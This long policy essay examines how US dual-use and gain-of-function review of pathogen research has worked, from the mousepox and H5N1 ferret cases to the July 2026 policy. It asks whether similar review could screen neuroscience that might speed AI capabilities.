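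A study's purpose was probably a better guide to whether it would advance AI when few AI developers read neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats took 21 years to inspire a first program. Now Flourish and Astera employ people to look for such ideas, so a promising result from a study of memory loss is much less likely to go unnoticed in a journal. The researchers who found it may also be offered jobs. Such a use would hardly surprise neuroscientists, since the MRC laboratory that helped map the male fly's nervous system already expects connectomics to encourage brain-inspired AI.

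However, nobody has yet shown that any AI product's abilities come from a connectome or brain recordings. The U-Net spread from biomedical imaging to image generators, but it is a tool for analysing images and contains no discovery about the brain. Meta's Neural Band reads signals from the body but doesn't make Meta's AI more intelligent. Flourish is very new, and AI companies could be using brain data in secret, though a large benefit would be hard to hide for long.

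The money doesn't settle the matter either, because venture investors expect most of their bets to fail. Suppose Flourish would be worth $100 billion (an invented figure) if it found an efficient learning algorithm in the brain, and nothing otherwise. A valuation of $2.5 billion would then make sense to an investor who gave it a 2.5% chance of success. Even that chance would be enough to worry someone who believes such an algorithm could be catastrophic.

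## How dual-use review works in the life sciences, and its record

Biologists who study dangerous germs have faced a similar worry for more than twenty years, because an experiment that helps doctors prepare for an outbreak can also show someone how to start one. The US government has tried to manage this risk with a series of review policies. The record of those policies is the best evidence we have on whether reviewers can recognise research that might be misused.

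### An accident with mousepox

In 2001 a team in Australia reported that it had unintentionally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, more lethal. The researchers were trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control plagues of mice, and had added a gene for an immune signal to the virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. Other scientists worried that the same change might help smallpox overcome the smallpox vaccine.

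Mousepox was one of the cases a committee of the US National Research Council considered in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). People usually call it the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe it as the foundation for later US policy on dual-use biology. The committee wanted someone to review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before they went ahead. These were experiments that would:

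- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a germ more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- help a germ spread more easily;
- change which species a germ can infect;
- help a germ escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

The committee hoped scientists would do most of the checking themselves, through university safety committees and journal editors. It also asked for a national board to advise them, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can only give advice.

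In 2007 the board proposed defining dual-use research of concern (DURC) as research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or security. The word "directly" matters because almost any advance in microbiology could help an attacker indirectly.

### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily.

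Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam gave the H5N1 bird flu virus three mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret, because ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do. After ten rounds, the virus could travel through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages. As few as five mutations separated it from the wild virus. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the 2009 pandemic swine flu virus, and that hybrid also spread between ferrets.

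Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked the board for advice. In December the board recommended that both journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments.

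The board's advice would work only if officials could give the missing details to people who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. The government couldn't find a practical way to do this, partly because of export and freedom of information laws. In February 2012 a group made up mostly of flu experts met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

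The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board heard more about how the findings could help surveillance. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do the same. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his final paper to *Science*. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

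People still disagree about whether the board was right to change its mind. Either way, it had little chance of containing the information, because it first saw the research after the experiments were over and other scientists had heard the results. A reviewer who had read the proposals could have asked for different experiments.

The researchers' halt, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two documents on new rules in February 2013, a month after the work resumed. One described how officials would decide whether to fund experiments like Fouchier's, so that review would come before the work began.

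### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, on the day the board began its second look at the flu papers. It told federal agencies to review the research they funded and find projects that involved one of 15 listed germs and toxins and were likely to have one of seven effects. The germs and toxins included anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. The effects resembled the Fink committee's list, but officials dropped weaponisation and added making a population more susceptible to a germ and recreating an extinct germ.

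A second policy, published in 2014, gave universities and other research institutions much of the work:

1. A researcher told the institution about any project with a listed agent.
2. A committee at the institution decided whether the project could have one of the seven effects and, if so, whether it was DURC.
3. The institution reported the result to the funder within 30 days.
4. If the project was DURC, the institution had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. This could mean safer experiments, closer supervision or care over what the team published.

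This system was easy to apply because anyone could check whether a germ was among the 15 on the list. But the list left out new germs, such as the virus that causes Covid, and old ones that nobody had thought to include, so these escaped review.

A 2022 experiment at Boston University exposed other weaknesses in dual-use review. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the Covid virus and infected mice with the result. Headlines described a deadly new strain, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the new virus was less lethal to the mice than the original strain. The university replied to NIH that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to ask. This dispute over who should have reviewed the work took place after the researchers had finished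 it.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

Accidents at government laboratories led to stricter rules. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that a mistake might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. It also emerged that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a building on the NIH campus.

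In October 2014, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Officials meant to use the pause to decide which experiments were worth the risk. It lasted until December 2017.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, ended the pause by adopting a new procedure. The *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, from the department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), describes it as a review by experts from several fields before HHS decides on funding. The reviewers weighed a project's scientific and medical benefits against its risks and considered how to reduce those risks. They looked only at proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.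 This roughly meant a germ that someone had made more contagious or deadly, and that could spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill.

Very few proposals reached the reviewers. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* and ASPR's *Research Reviews* give these cases:

| Year of referral | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu spreads through the air | NIH funded it |
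| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | NIH funded it until August 2020 |
| 2019 | Not public | NIH's infectious disease institute recommended removing the enhanced-pathogen work and did not fund it |
| 2024 | Not public | The institute funded none of it |

In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Britschgi (2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*) complains that the panel let almost everything through unchanged. That may fairly describe the panel's advice, but in two of these four cases the funder left out the risky work. A stronger criticism is that the panel received few referrals. Under the framework, officials at the funding agency decided which proposals to send, so the panel could not judge a project that those officials had overlooked or wanted to approve.

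### What the reviewers never saw

The best-known example is US-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers altered bat coronaviruses. Britschgi writes that NIH funded these experiments even during the pause, and that the HHS panel never vetted them after 2017. NIH said the experiments didn't meet the definition because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people.

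In one of the experiments, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH called the result unexpected and later said that the American charity responsible for the grant had failed to report it promptly. The episode shows that a project can pass an initial check and then produce the kind of result the check was meant to screen for. It doesn't show that this research caused the pandemic, because the viruses in these studies were only distantly related to the one that causes Covid (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024).

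In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the 2017 framework. GAO found that only three reviews had taken place by then, all of NIH proposals. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the panel's recommendations were not binding. Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* says that GAO asked HHS to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". Without one, two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal.

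The focus on very deadly germs was another gap. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads so easily that it has killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) describe a draft in which the advisory board proposed also reviewing work on less deadly germs. The board was also discussing software that might identify ways to make a germ spread faster.

### A policy that never took effect

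In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the separate rules into one policy, due to take effect a year later. The policy extended DURC review to many more germs and kept a second, department-level review for research that might create a pathogen with pandemic potential.

People on both sides of the argument liked much of the new policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who worries about obstructing useful research, also welcomed it, although she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

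The people who would have to apply the policy were less happy with it. Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days in October 2024. The participants supported the policy's aims, but many found the text repetitive and hard to understand. One feared that two institutions would read the same rules quite differently, and another said that the people in charge "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also objected that the government expected a lot of extra administration without paying for it. Because the policy covered only federally funded research, some thought risky projects might move elsewhere.

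On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to write a replacement, end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and suspend such research elsewhere until the new rules were ready. Within two days, NIH stopped considering new grants that met the order's definition. In June, NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would also suspend or end existing ones.

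The order set a deadline of 2 September 2025 for the replacement, and the White House missed it by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts before it let him go in August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. Most of the arguments he heard were about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process for national security reasons.

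### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and those before it. The White House approved it on 20 July and released it on 28 July. Earlier policies mostly required extra review, but this one bars federal funding for some research.

It restricts two categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern", and divides each of them in two:

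| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | None |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Only after an independent body has reviewed it |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | None |
| Other research abroad that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after the agency has assessed the risk and the institution's safeguards |

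The ban on work in countries of concern applies to all life sciences, so it would also cover a study of sleep.

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
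3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as more patients than hospitals can handle or serious damage to farming. The harm can come from information as well as from an escaped germ.

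These outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change is that they now apply to any biological agent, not only to those on a list. Officials call this a shift from a "list-based approach" to a "risk-based approach". Work on a germ no longer escapes review just because the germ is unlisted, but researchers must now judge what their work might lead to, whereas before they could often just check the list.

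That judgement may be difficult. Suppose a team wants to expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new antibiotic to see how resistance develops. The work would aim at the third outcome, so the judgement would depend on whether resistant bacteria in one laboratory could seriously harm society. One reviewer might say no, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors could use other drugs. Another might worry that the bacteria would escape and resist those drugs too. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase helps separate research the government won't fund from research it may fund after review.

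### Who decides, and what happens if they are wrong

Review under the new policy begins with the lead researcher and can go through several stages:

1. The researcher states in writing whether a proposal might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying.
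3. The funding agency checks these statements. If it is considering a flagged proposal, it asks for a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that they won't produce any of the banned results.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the institution's committee checks the work at least once a year.

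The independent body will include specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and the government will publish their names. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared safe. This improves on the 2017 framework, whose panel saw only what officials sent it. But if the body picks proposals at random, a researcher who wrongly declares a proposal safe has at least a 75% chance of avoiding an audit.

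NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be able to assess their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story from *Science*. That is only partly true, because the independent body makes a recommendation but the agency makes the final decision. Britschgi reports that fully independent oversight would need an act of Congress. A Senate committee approved such a bill in 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a separate security board for the life sciences.

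If researchers think their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise or report it, and their institutions, can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. Funding agreements must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, so a false statement could expose an institution to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

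Private research is harder for the government to control. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that no general federal law enforces laboratory safety, although one programme regulates who may hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. An institution that receives federal life-science money must now report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. An institution that takes no federal money does not have to, though the government "strongly" encourages it to set up similar reviews.

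### Artificial intelligence in biology

The policy's ordinary rules apply when a team seeks federal money to make a virus designed by an AI system. But the policy allows funding for purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. For now, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

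Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this light approach with the government's own 2025 warning that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. A computer file can't infect anyone by accident, so it makes some sense to treat it differently from a live virus. But if the main worry is what others could do with the information, a published design might be as dangerous as a published experiment.

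### The complaint that review stops too little

Critics who want stricter rules can point to the few referrals after 2017, the Wuhan experiments and, more recently, NIH's response to the executive order. In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects under the order, but Britschgi reports that almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent opponent of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of ignoring the order by not reporting their own projects. He said dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list.

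That is one side's account, and NIH said it strongly supported the order. But staff who have spent years choosing and supporting projects are likely to see the projects' benefits more readily than their dangers. Universities have this problem too. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements.

The same article describes some critics' view that the riskiest experiments are indefensible however carefully people review them, because no precaution can fully allow for human error in a high-security laboratory. Others argue that researchers could learn much of what they need from less dangerous substitutes. Virologists reply that these substitutes often differ in the respects that matter, such as how easily a virus infects people or how long it survives outside the body.

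### The complaint that review stops useful work

The same 40 suspensions also angered scientists who want fewer restrictions. About half of the projects involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses. By late November 2026, the projects had been on hold for about 16 months, a third of a four-year grant.

The new policy hasn't yet released the projects on hold. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that the projects would stay on hold until NIH had its own rules and the independent body was ready. Agencies had 120 days to publish their rules, a deadline that fell on 17 November, counting from the date on the policy. A week later, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's regulatory news page for its researchers, still told them to watch for the guidance.

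ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports strong oversight but thinks the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, fears that severe penalties will lead scientists to avoid valuable research. Gronvall goes further and thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. A rule that penalises them for failing to recognise an unexpected danger therefore gives them a reason to avoid experiments with uncertain results.

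Even Lipsitch, who gave the 2024 policy an A minus, is unsure about its replacement. He thinks the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The new policy is also inconsistent, which won't help officials apply it. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose research might involve dangerous gain-of-function, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180.

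### How both complaints can be right

It may seem odd to accuse the same system of stopping too little and too much, but any review that looks for rare dangers among many harmless projects is likely to do both. Suppose agencies receive 60,000 life-science proposals a year and 20 of them are truly dangerous. Reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

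| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals | 16 | 4 |
| Harmless proposals | about 600 | about 59,380 |

About 97% of the flagged proposals would be harmless, and reviewers would still miss four dangerous ones. They could catch more of the four by flagging anything doubtful, but they would then delay many more harmless projects. They can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling dangerous proposals from harmless ones, for example by using clearer definitions.

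The example can also be used to estimate the work involved. If researchers and their institutions spent an hour on the statement for each proposal, that would take 60,000 hours a year, or about 33 people working full time. If each flagged proposal needed 100 hours of assessment, that would add about the same number of hours. This is modest for a whole country's life sciences. Delays to good projects probably do more harm, and so may the loss of research that scientists never propose because they don't want the trouble of review.

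Nobody can replace these invented figures with real ones yet. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS doesn't consistently disclose how it weighs risks and benefits, or how many projects involve potentially dangerous pathogens. Even full disclosure would leave out the accidents review prevented and the treatments it delayed.

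## Would dual-use review work for brain research?

People who worry about spillover could try to extend the review system for research on dangerous germs to cover brain research. Part of that system already applies to neuroscientists in the United States, though not because of AI.

### What neuroscientists already have to do

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy defines life sciences research as research on living organisms, viruses or their products, in any branch of biology. That appears to include all of neuroscience, from fly maps to implant trials. But the rules on dangerous gain-of-function research apply only to work with a "biological agent", which means a microbe, a toxin from a living thing, or other infectious material such as the prions that cause mad cow disease. Fruit flies, implants and learning rules don't fit that definition.

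A neuroscience laboratory seeking federal money therefore has the same basic duties as any other life-science laboratory, and none of them concerns AI. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, and must keep checking during the work. The application must name the key staff and any foreign collaborators, and the institution must train its researchers every year. The ban on funding work in countries of concern also applies.

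Most neuroscientists can answer no to the question about dangerous research. A few will have to think about it because they use toxins or viruses as tools. Some trace connections between neurons with a rabies virus altered to infect only certain cells, and changing which tissues a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes in the policy. The altered virus normally lacks a gene it needs to spread, so it is very unlikely to harm society, but the researcher still has to consider the question. UCLA told its researchers that they didn't need to do anything immediately.

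Some of the policy's wording comes close to covering AI. Researchers must consider "technological" and "informational" risks, and the policy counts information hazards, meaning harm from what people learn, as serious consequences. But these passages apply only to projects that use a biological agent. The category for risky research abroad doesn't have that limit and covers any life sciences research that is done in a country with inadequate oversight and could threaten economic or national security. An official who considered brain-derived AI a security threat could try to apply this category to a foreign brain-mapping project. However, the official would have to judge the foreign institution by American standards for laboratory safety and security, which don't deal with AI.

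### The case for extending review

Unlike the advisory board in the bird flu case, a funder can act before a result exists, by asking for different experiments or a plan for handling the data. A large brain map takes years to make, so a funder has plenty of time to do this.

The move away from lists also makes the system easier to extend. The 2024 policy tied DURC to particular groups of germs and toxins, as NIH explained to its researchers, so it could not have covered a learning rule. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new approach as "centered on the potential consequences of research". If officials removed the biological agents and the seven outcomes from the definition, the remaining test would be whether experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" that a project will seriously harm public health, the economy or national security, which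 makes sense for brain research.

Review might also be useful even if it stopped very little. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose extending the DURC system to language models. They hope to make people more aware of the risks and to share responsibility among everyone involved, from the researcher to the final user, without banning research on these models. In biology, NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* already urges scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, including those the policy doesn't restrict. A neuroscientist who did the same for AI might decide to map a circuit for hunger before one for learning, with little loss to anyone.

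Brain research may suit this kind of review better than AI does. Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that DURC rules work mainly through government funding, which most developers of language models don't need. Governments and charities have paid for most brain research, so they could influence a project long before any AI company learned of it.

### Where the two fields differ

| | Dangerous germs | Brain research that could advance AI |
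|---|---|---|
| What is the hazard? | A germ that spreads or kills more easily, or the instructions for making one | A finding, dataset or tool that makes AI more capable |
| Can one result cause harm? | Yes, if the germ escapes or someone repeats the experiment | Only if a developer builds it into a working system, probably along with many other advances |
| Who might suffer, and when? | People near the laboratory within days, and perhaps people everywhere within months | Perhaps everyone, years later, or nobody |
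| Who can judge? | Microbiologists and biosafety specialists | People who know both neuroscience and what AI companies still lack |
| Who pays? | Governments fund much of the work | Governments and charities, but also private groups such as Flourish and Astera |
| Can anyone withhold the results? | To some extent, and an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill | Datasets perhaps, but a learning rule might fit on one line |
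| What do other countries do? | A treaty bans biological weapons, but laboratory rules vary | No treaty covers AI methods, and several countries study the brain intensively |

Reviewers of germ research largely agree about what they want to prevent, such as the escape of a more contagious flu virus. Many neuroscientists and funders, however, openly hope for better AI. Two reviewers could agree on what a project would do for AI but disagree about whether that was a risk or a reason to fund the work.

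It is also unclear what would count as misuse. DURC is research that someone could directly misapply, but a company that used a published learning rule to improve its AI would be doing something legal and ordinary. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that we don't hold the makers of kitchen knives responsible for stabbings, so they suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm rather than the mere possibility of a bad use. The cortex's learning rule is still unknown, so nobody can demonstrate that it has this potential.

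Finding qualified reviewers would be difficult too. The policy lists more than a dozen kinds of expert for the new independent review body, but none in neuroscience or machine learning. The government could add both, though many of the people who know best what would help a leading AI company work for one, and the policy bars members with conflicts of interest. Huxiu reports that even in biology, scientists complain that they can't easily tell in advance whether an experiment would break the new rules.

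In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the critic of emulation research doubts that funders can make such judgements, because people who funded AI safety work often failed to see that it would make AI more capable. The critic compares them to a used-car buyer who knows there is probably a good car on the lot but can't tell which it is. A reader who supports brain mapping replied that funders should learn from these failures and examine each argument more carefully, starting from strong suspicion. That is reasonable, but the same reader thinks researchers often sincerely mistake capability work for safety work and will convince regulators too.

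Withholding results would be harder than in the flu case. According to this reader, knowledge of the cortex comes from thousands of small studies, and much of what the critic fears is already public. American funders also push for openness. Harvard Medical School tells its researchers that papers from NIH-funded work must be free to read on publication, and that most grant holders have had to report their progress on sharing data since October 2026. NIH would have to make exceptions to its own rules to ask a neuroscientist to keep a finding secret.

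Review in one country also achieves less when the hazard is an idea. If the United States stops a dangerous flu experiment, it at least prevents an accident in an American laboratory. If it stops a study of the cortex and a team in another country publishes the same finding a year later, it has only delayed the finding by a year. That delay could still be valuable to someone who thinks AI safety researchers urgently need more time, but it is a much smaller benefit than preventing the discovery.

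### Three projects and two tests

Three examples help show whether dual-use review would work for brain research: the release of a fly connectome, a trial of a speech implant, and a study of memory loss in mice that turns out to identify the cortex's learning rule. The first two are real kinds of project, but the third is hypothetical.

Under the current DURC test, a reviewer asks whether a project uses a biological agent, whether it could have one of the seven outcomes, and whether the result could seriously harm society. All three projects are cleared at the first question, assuming the mouse study uses no viruses or toxins.

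No government has a test for AI spillover. A simple one might be whether a project has a non-trivial chance of producing something that makes general-purpose AI noticeably more capable.

A cautious reviewer would probably flag the fly map, because neuroscientists expect such maps to inspire better AI. But the experiments so far give leading AI companies no reason to copy a fly's brain, so the flag looks like a false alarm. Acting on it would have made biologists wait for a map they use constantly, or do without it.

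The outcome for the speech implant is harder to predict. One reviewer might pass it because an implant records a tiny part of the brain and shows little about how people learn. Another might flag it because brain recordings have slightly improved small speech models, and a trial could produce thousands of hours of recordings. Both would be applying the test correctly, because it depends on what each reviewer considers "noticeable". On present evidence, flagging the trial would be a false alarm, and it would harm patients.

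The memory study would probably pass review. The researchers would propose to study how certain synapses weaken in ageing mice, as many others do, and they wouldn't know that they were about to find a general rule. A reviewer who saw the results might recognise their importance, but by then the team would have discussed them with colleagues and perhaps presented them at a conference.

| Project | DURC test | AI test on the proposal | AI test on the results | Likely effect on leading AI systems |
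|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | Pass | Probably flag | Reviewers disagree | Little or none |
| Speech implant trial | Pass | Reviewers disagree | Probably pass | Little or none |
| Cortical learning rule | Pass | Probably pass | Flag | Possibly large |

The DURC test never flags the only project here that might matter, and the AI test flags it too late to change the experiments. The AI test also raises one or two false alarms, while the DURC test raises none.

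Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Grinbaum and Adomaitis tried to adapt all seven DURC categories to AI, and some of the results are strained. For example, they match changing which hosts a germ can infect with making language models cheaper, which lets more people misuse them. They conclude that research on language models and generative AI in general can count as DURC. That may raise awareness, but if a whole field qualifies, the label doesn't help a reviewer choose between projects.

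A funder might do better with a narrower test that flags only projects aiming to explain how synapses in the cortex change with experience. The fly map and the speech implant would pass, and the memory study would get a closer look. This is probably the most promising version of review, because it focuses on the discovery that worries people most. But it would also catch much research on dementia, stroke and epilepsy, and it relies on the assumption that wiring maps reveal little about learning, which Marblestone disputes.

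Researchers could also avoid such a test by describing their work differently. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that a team that rebuilt the 1918 flu virus mentioned historical curiosity as a motive, then late in revising its paper added that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Both motives may have been real. A neuroscientist could likewise truthfully describe the same experiment as a study of dementia or as a search for the brain's learning rule.

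### Screening 10,000 grants

As with germs, even a good reviewer would flag far more harmless projects than important ones. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 neuroscience grant proposals, and five of them would lead to something that matters for AI. A reviewer judges 90% of the important ones correctly, and 90% of the others. (All these figures are assumptions.)

- Of the 5 important proposals, the reviewer flags 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 on average.
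- Of the 9,995 others, the reviewer wrongly flags 9,995 × 0.1 = 999.5, or about 1,000.

Only about one flagged proposal in 223 would matter. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right about 99.95% of the proposals, so "right 90% of the time" is less impressive than it sounds. The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is:

| Share of proposals judged correctly | Important proposals caught, on average | Harmless proposals flagged |
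|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 of 5 | about 4,000 |
| 90% | 4.5 of 5 | about 1,000 |
| 99% | 4.95 of 5 | about 100 |
| 99.9% | nearly 5 of 5 | about 10 |

The funder could send the flagged proposals to a second reviewer. If that person was also right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently of the first, about 100 harmless proposals and four important ones would remain, which is a manageable number. But the two reviewers would probably have read the same papers and would make many of the same mistakes.

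Dangerous germ research may be just as rare among biology proposals, but biology reviewers can quickly dismiss most proposals because they involve no dangerous germ or toxin. Neuroscience reviewers have no equivalent shortcut, and 90% is probably optimistic. A reviewer of Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats would have had to foresee convolutional networks decades ahead. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language technology, cites earlier work by Kempner and colleagues, who thought dual uses were hard to identify ahead of time, particularly when a result's main use is beneficial. They preferred to forbid the misuse rather than the research.

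If a flag were correct, the funder would also face an awkward decision. In germ research, a team can often use a weakened strain or stop before the dangerous step. CITI Program, which trains researchers to comply with such rules, stresses that a risk-reduction plan under the July policy doesn't give a team permission to do dangerous work. But when the worry is that a team will find a learning rule, the discovery itself is the danger. The team can't change its experiments to avoid finding the rule and still learn how memory works. The funder would have to refuse the grant, try to keep the result secret, or pay for the work and accept the risk.

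### How flagging a result can advertise it

A list of flagged projects would help the people it was meant to hinder, and more accurate reviews would make it more useful to them. In the example, an AI company that picked one of the 10,000 proposals at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of choosing an important one. Picking from the flagged proposals would raise that chance to about 1 in 223, nine times higher. After the second review, it would be about 1 in 26.

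The funder could keep the list secret, but many people would see parts of it. Under the July policy, the institution's committee, the funding agency and the independent body would all see a flagged project. The risk-reduction plan may also include telling journals before the team submits a paper. The independent body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, although it can leave out sensitive details. Keeping the list secret might not help much anyway if colleagues noticed that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing on a promising subject.

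Flagging a paper could alert AI companies to its importance, but this matters only if they would otherwise overlook the result. Flourish and Astera would probably notice a clearly written paper on the cortex's learning rule without a government flag. A flag would reveal more if the finding's importance wasn't obvious, for example if it appeared in a supplement to a paper on ageing mice.

Software developers became interested in the male fly map because of publicity. Their video games were harmless, but a government warning that a particular dataset could speed up AI would publicize that dataset very effectively. A funder might therefore do less harm by not drawing attention to an obscure result than by formally restricting it.

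A funder could reduce the problem by putting the same question to every applicant, so that answering it revealed nothing, and discussing any concerns privately. It could also delay all datasets of a certain kind by the same period, without saying which ones worried it. But private discussions are hard for outsiders to check, and delaying every dataset of that kind would slow down many more researchers.

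### What delay would cost patients

If each of the 1,000 harmless proposals in the example waited 90 days, the July policy's target for independent review, the delays would add up to about 250 project-years. Many would be basic studies that could start three months late without much harm, but some patients can't wait that long.

People with ALS often die within two to five years of their first symptoms. For someone with two years left, 90 days is an eighth of that time. Suppose 2,000 people would be using a speech implant if it were available, and a review delayed its approval by 90 days. Together they would lose almost 500 years of easier communication. A delayed trial doesn't always delay the treatment by as much, since a company may be able to make up some of the time. But real delays can be much longer than the target, as with the NIH projects suspended since July 2025.

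Review delays would do little to slow AI. If reviewers held up an important study for 90 days and then approved it, AI developers would get the result at most 90 days later, and sooner if another team found it first. Review could make a larger difference only if the funder was willing to refuse or conceal research that might also help people with dementia.

A sensible funder would probably exempt implant trials from review, because they reveal little about how the brain learns. That would protect the patients in those trials, but not people waiting for treatments based on studies of memory.

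Copying the July policy's fast track unchanged would help the wrong projects. An agency can ask for a quicker review, which should take no more than 30 days, if a project responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. A speech implant for people with ALS would normally meet neither condition. But an intelligence agency that wanted to study the cortex to build better AI, as IARPA did with MICrONS, could plausibly claim its project was critical to national security.

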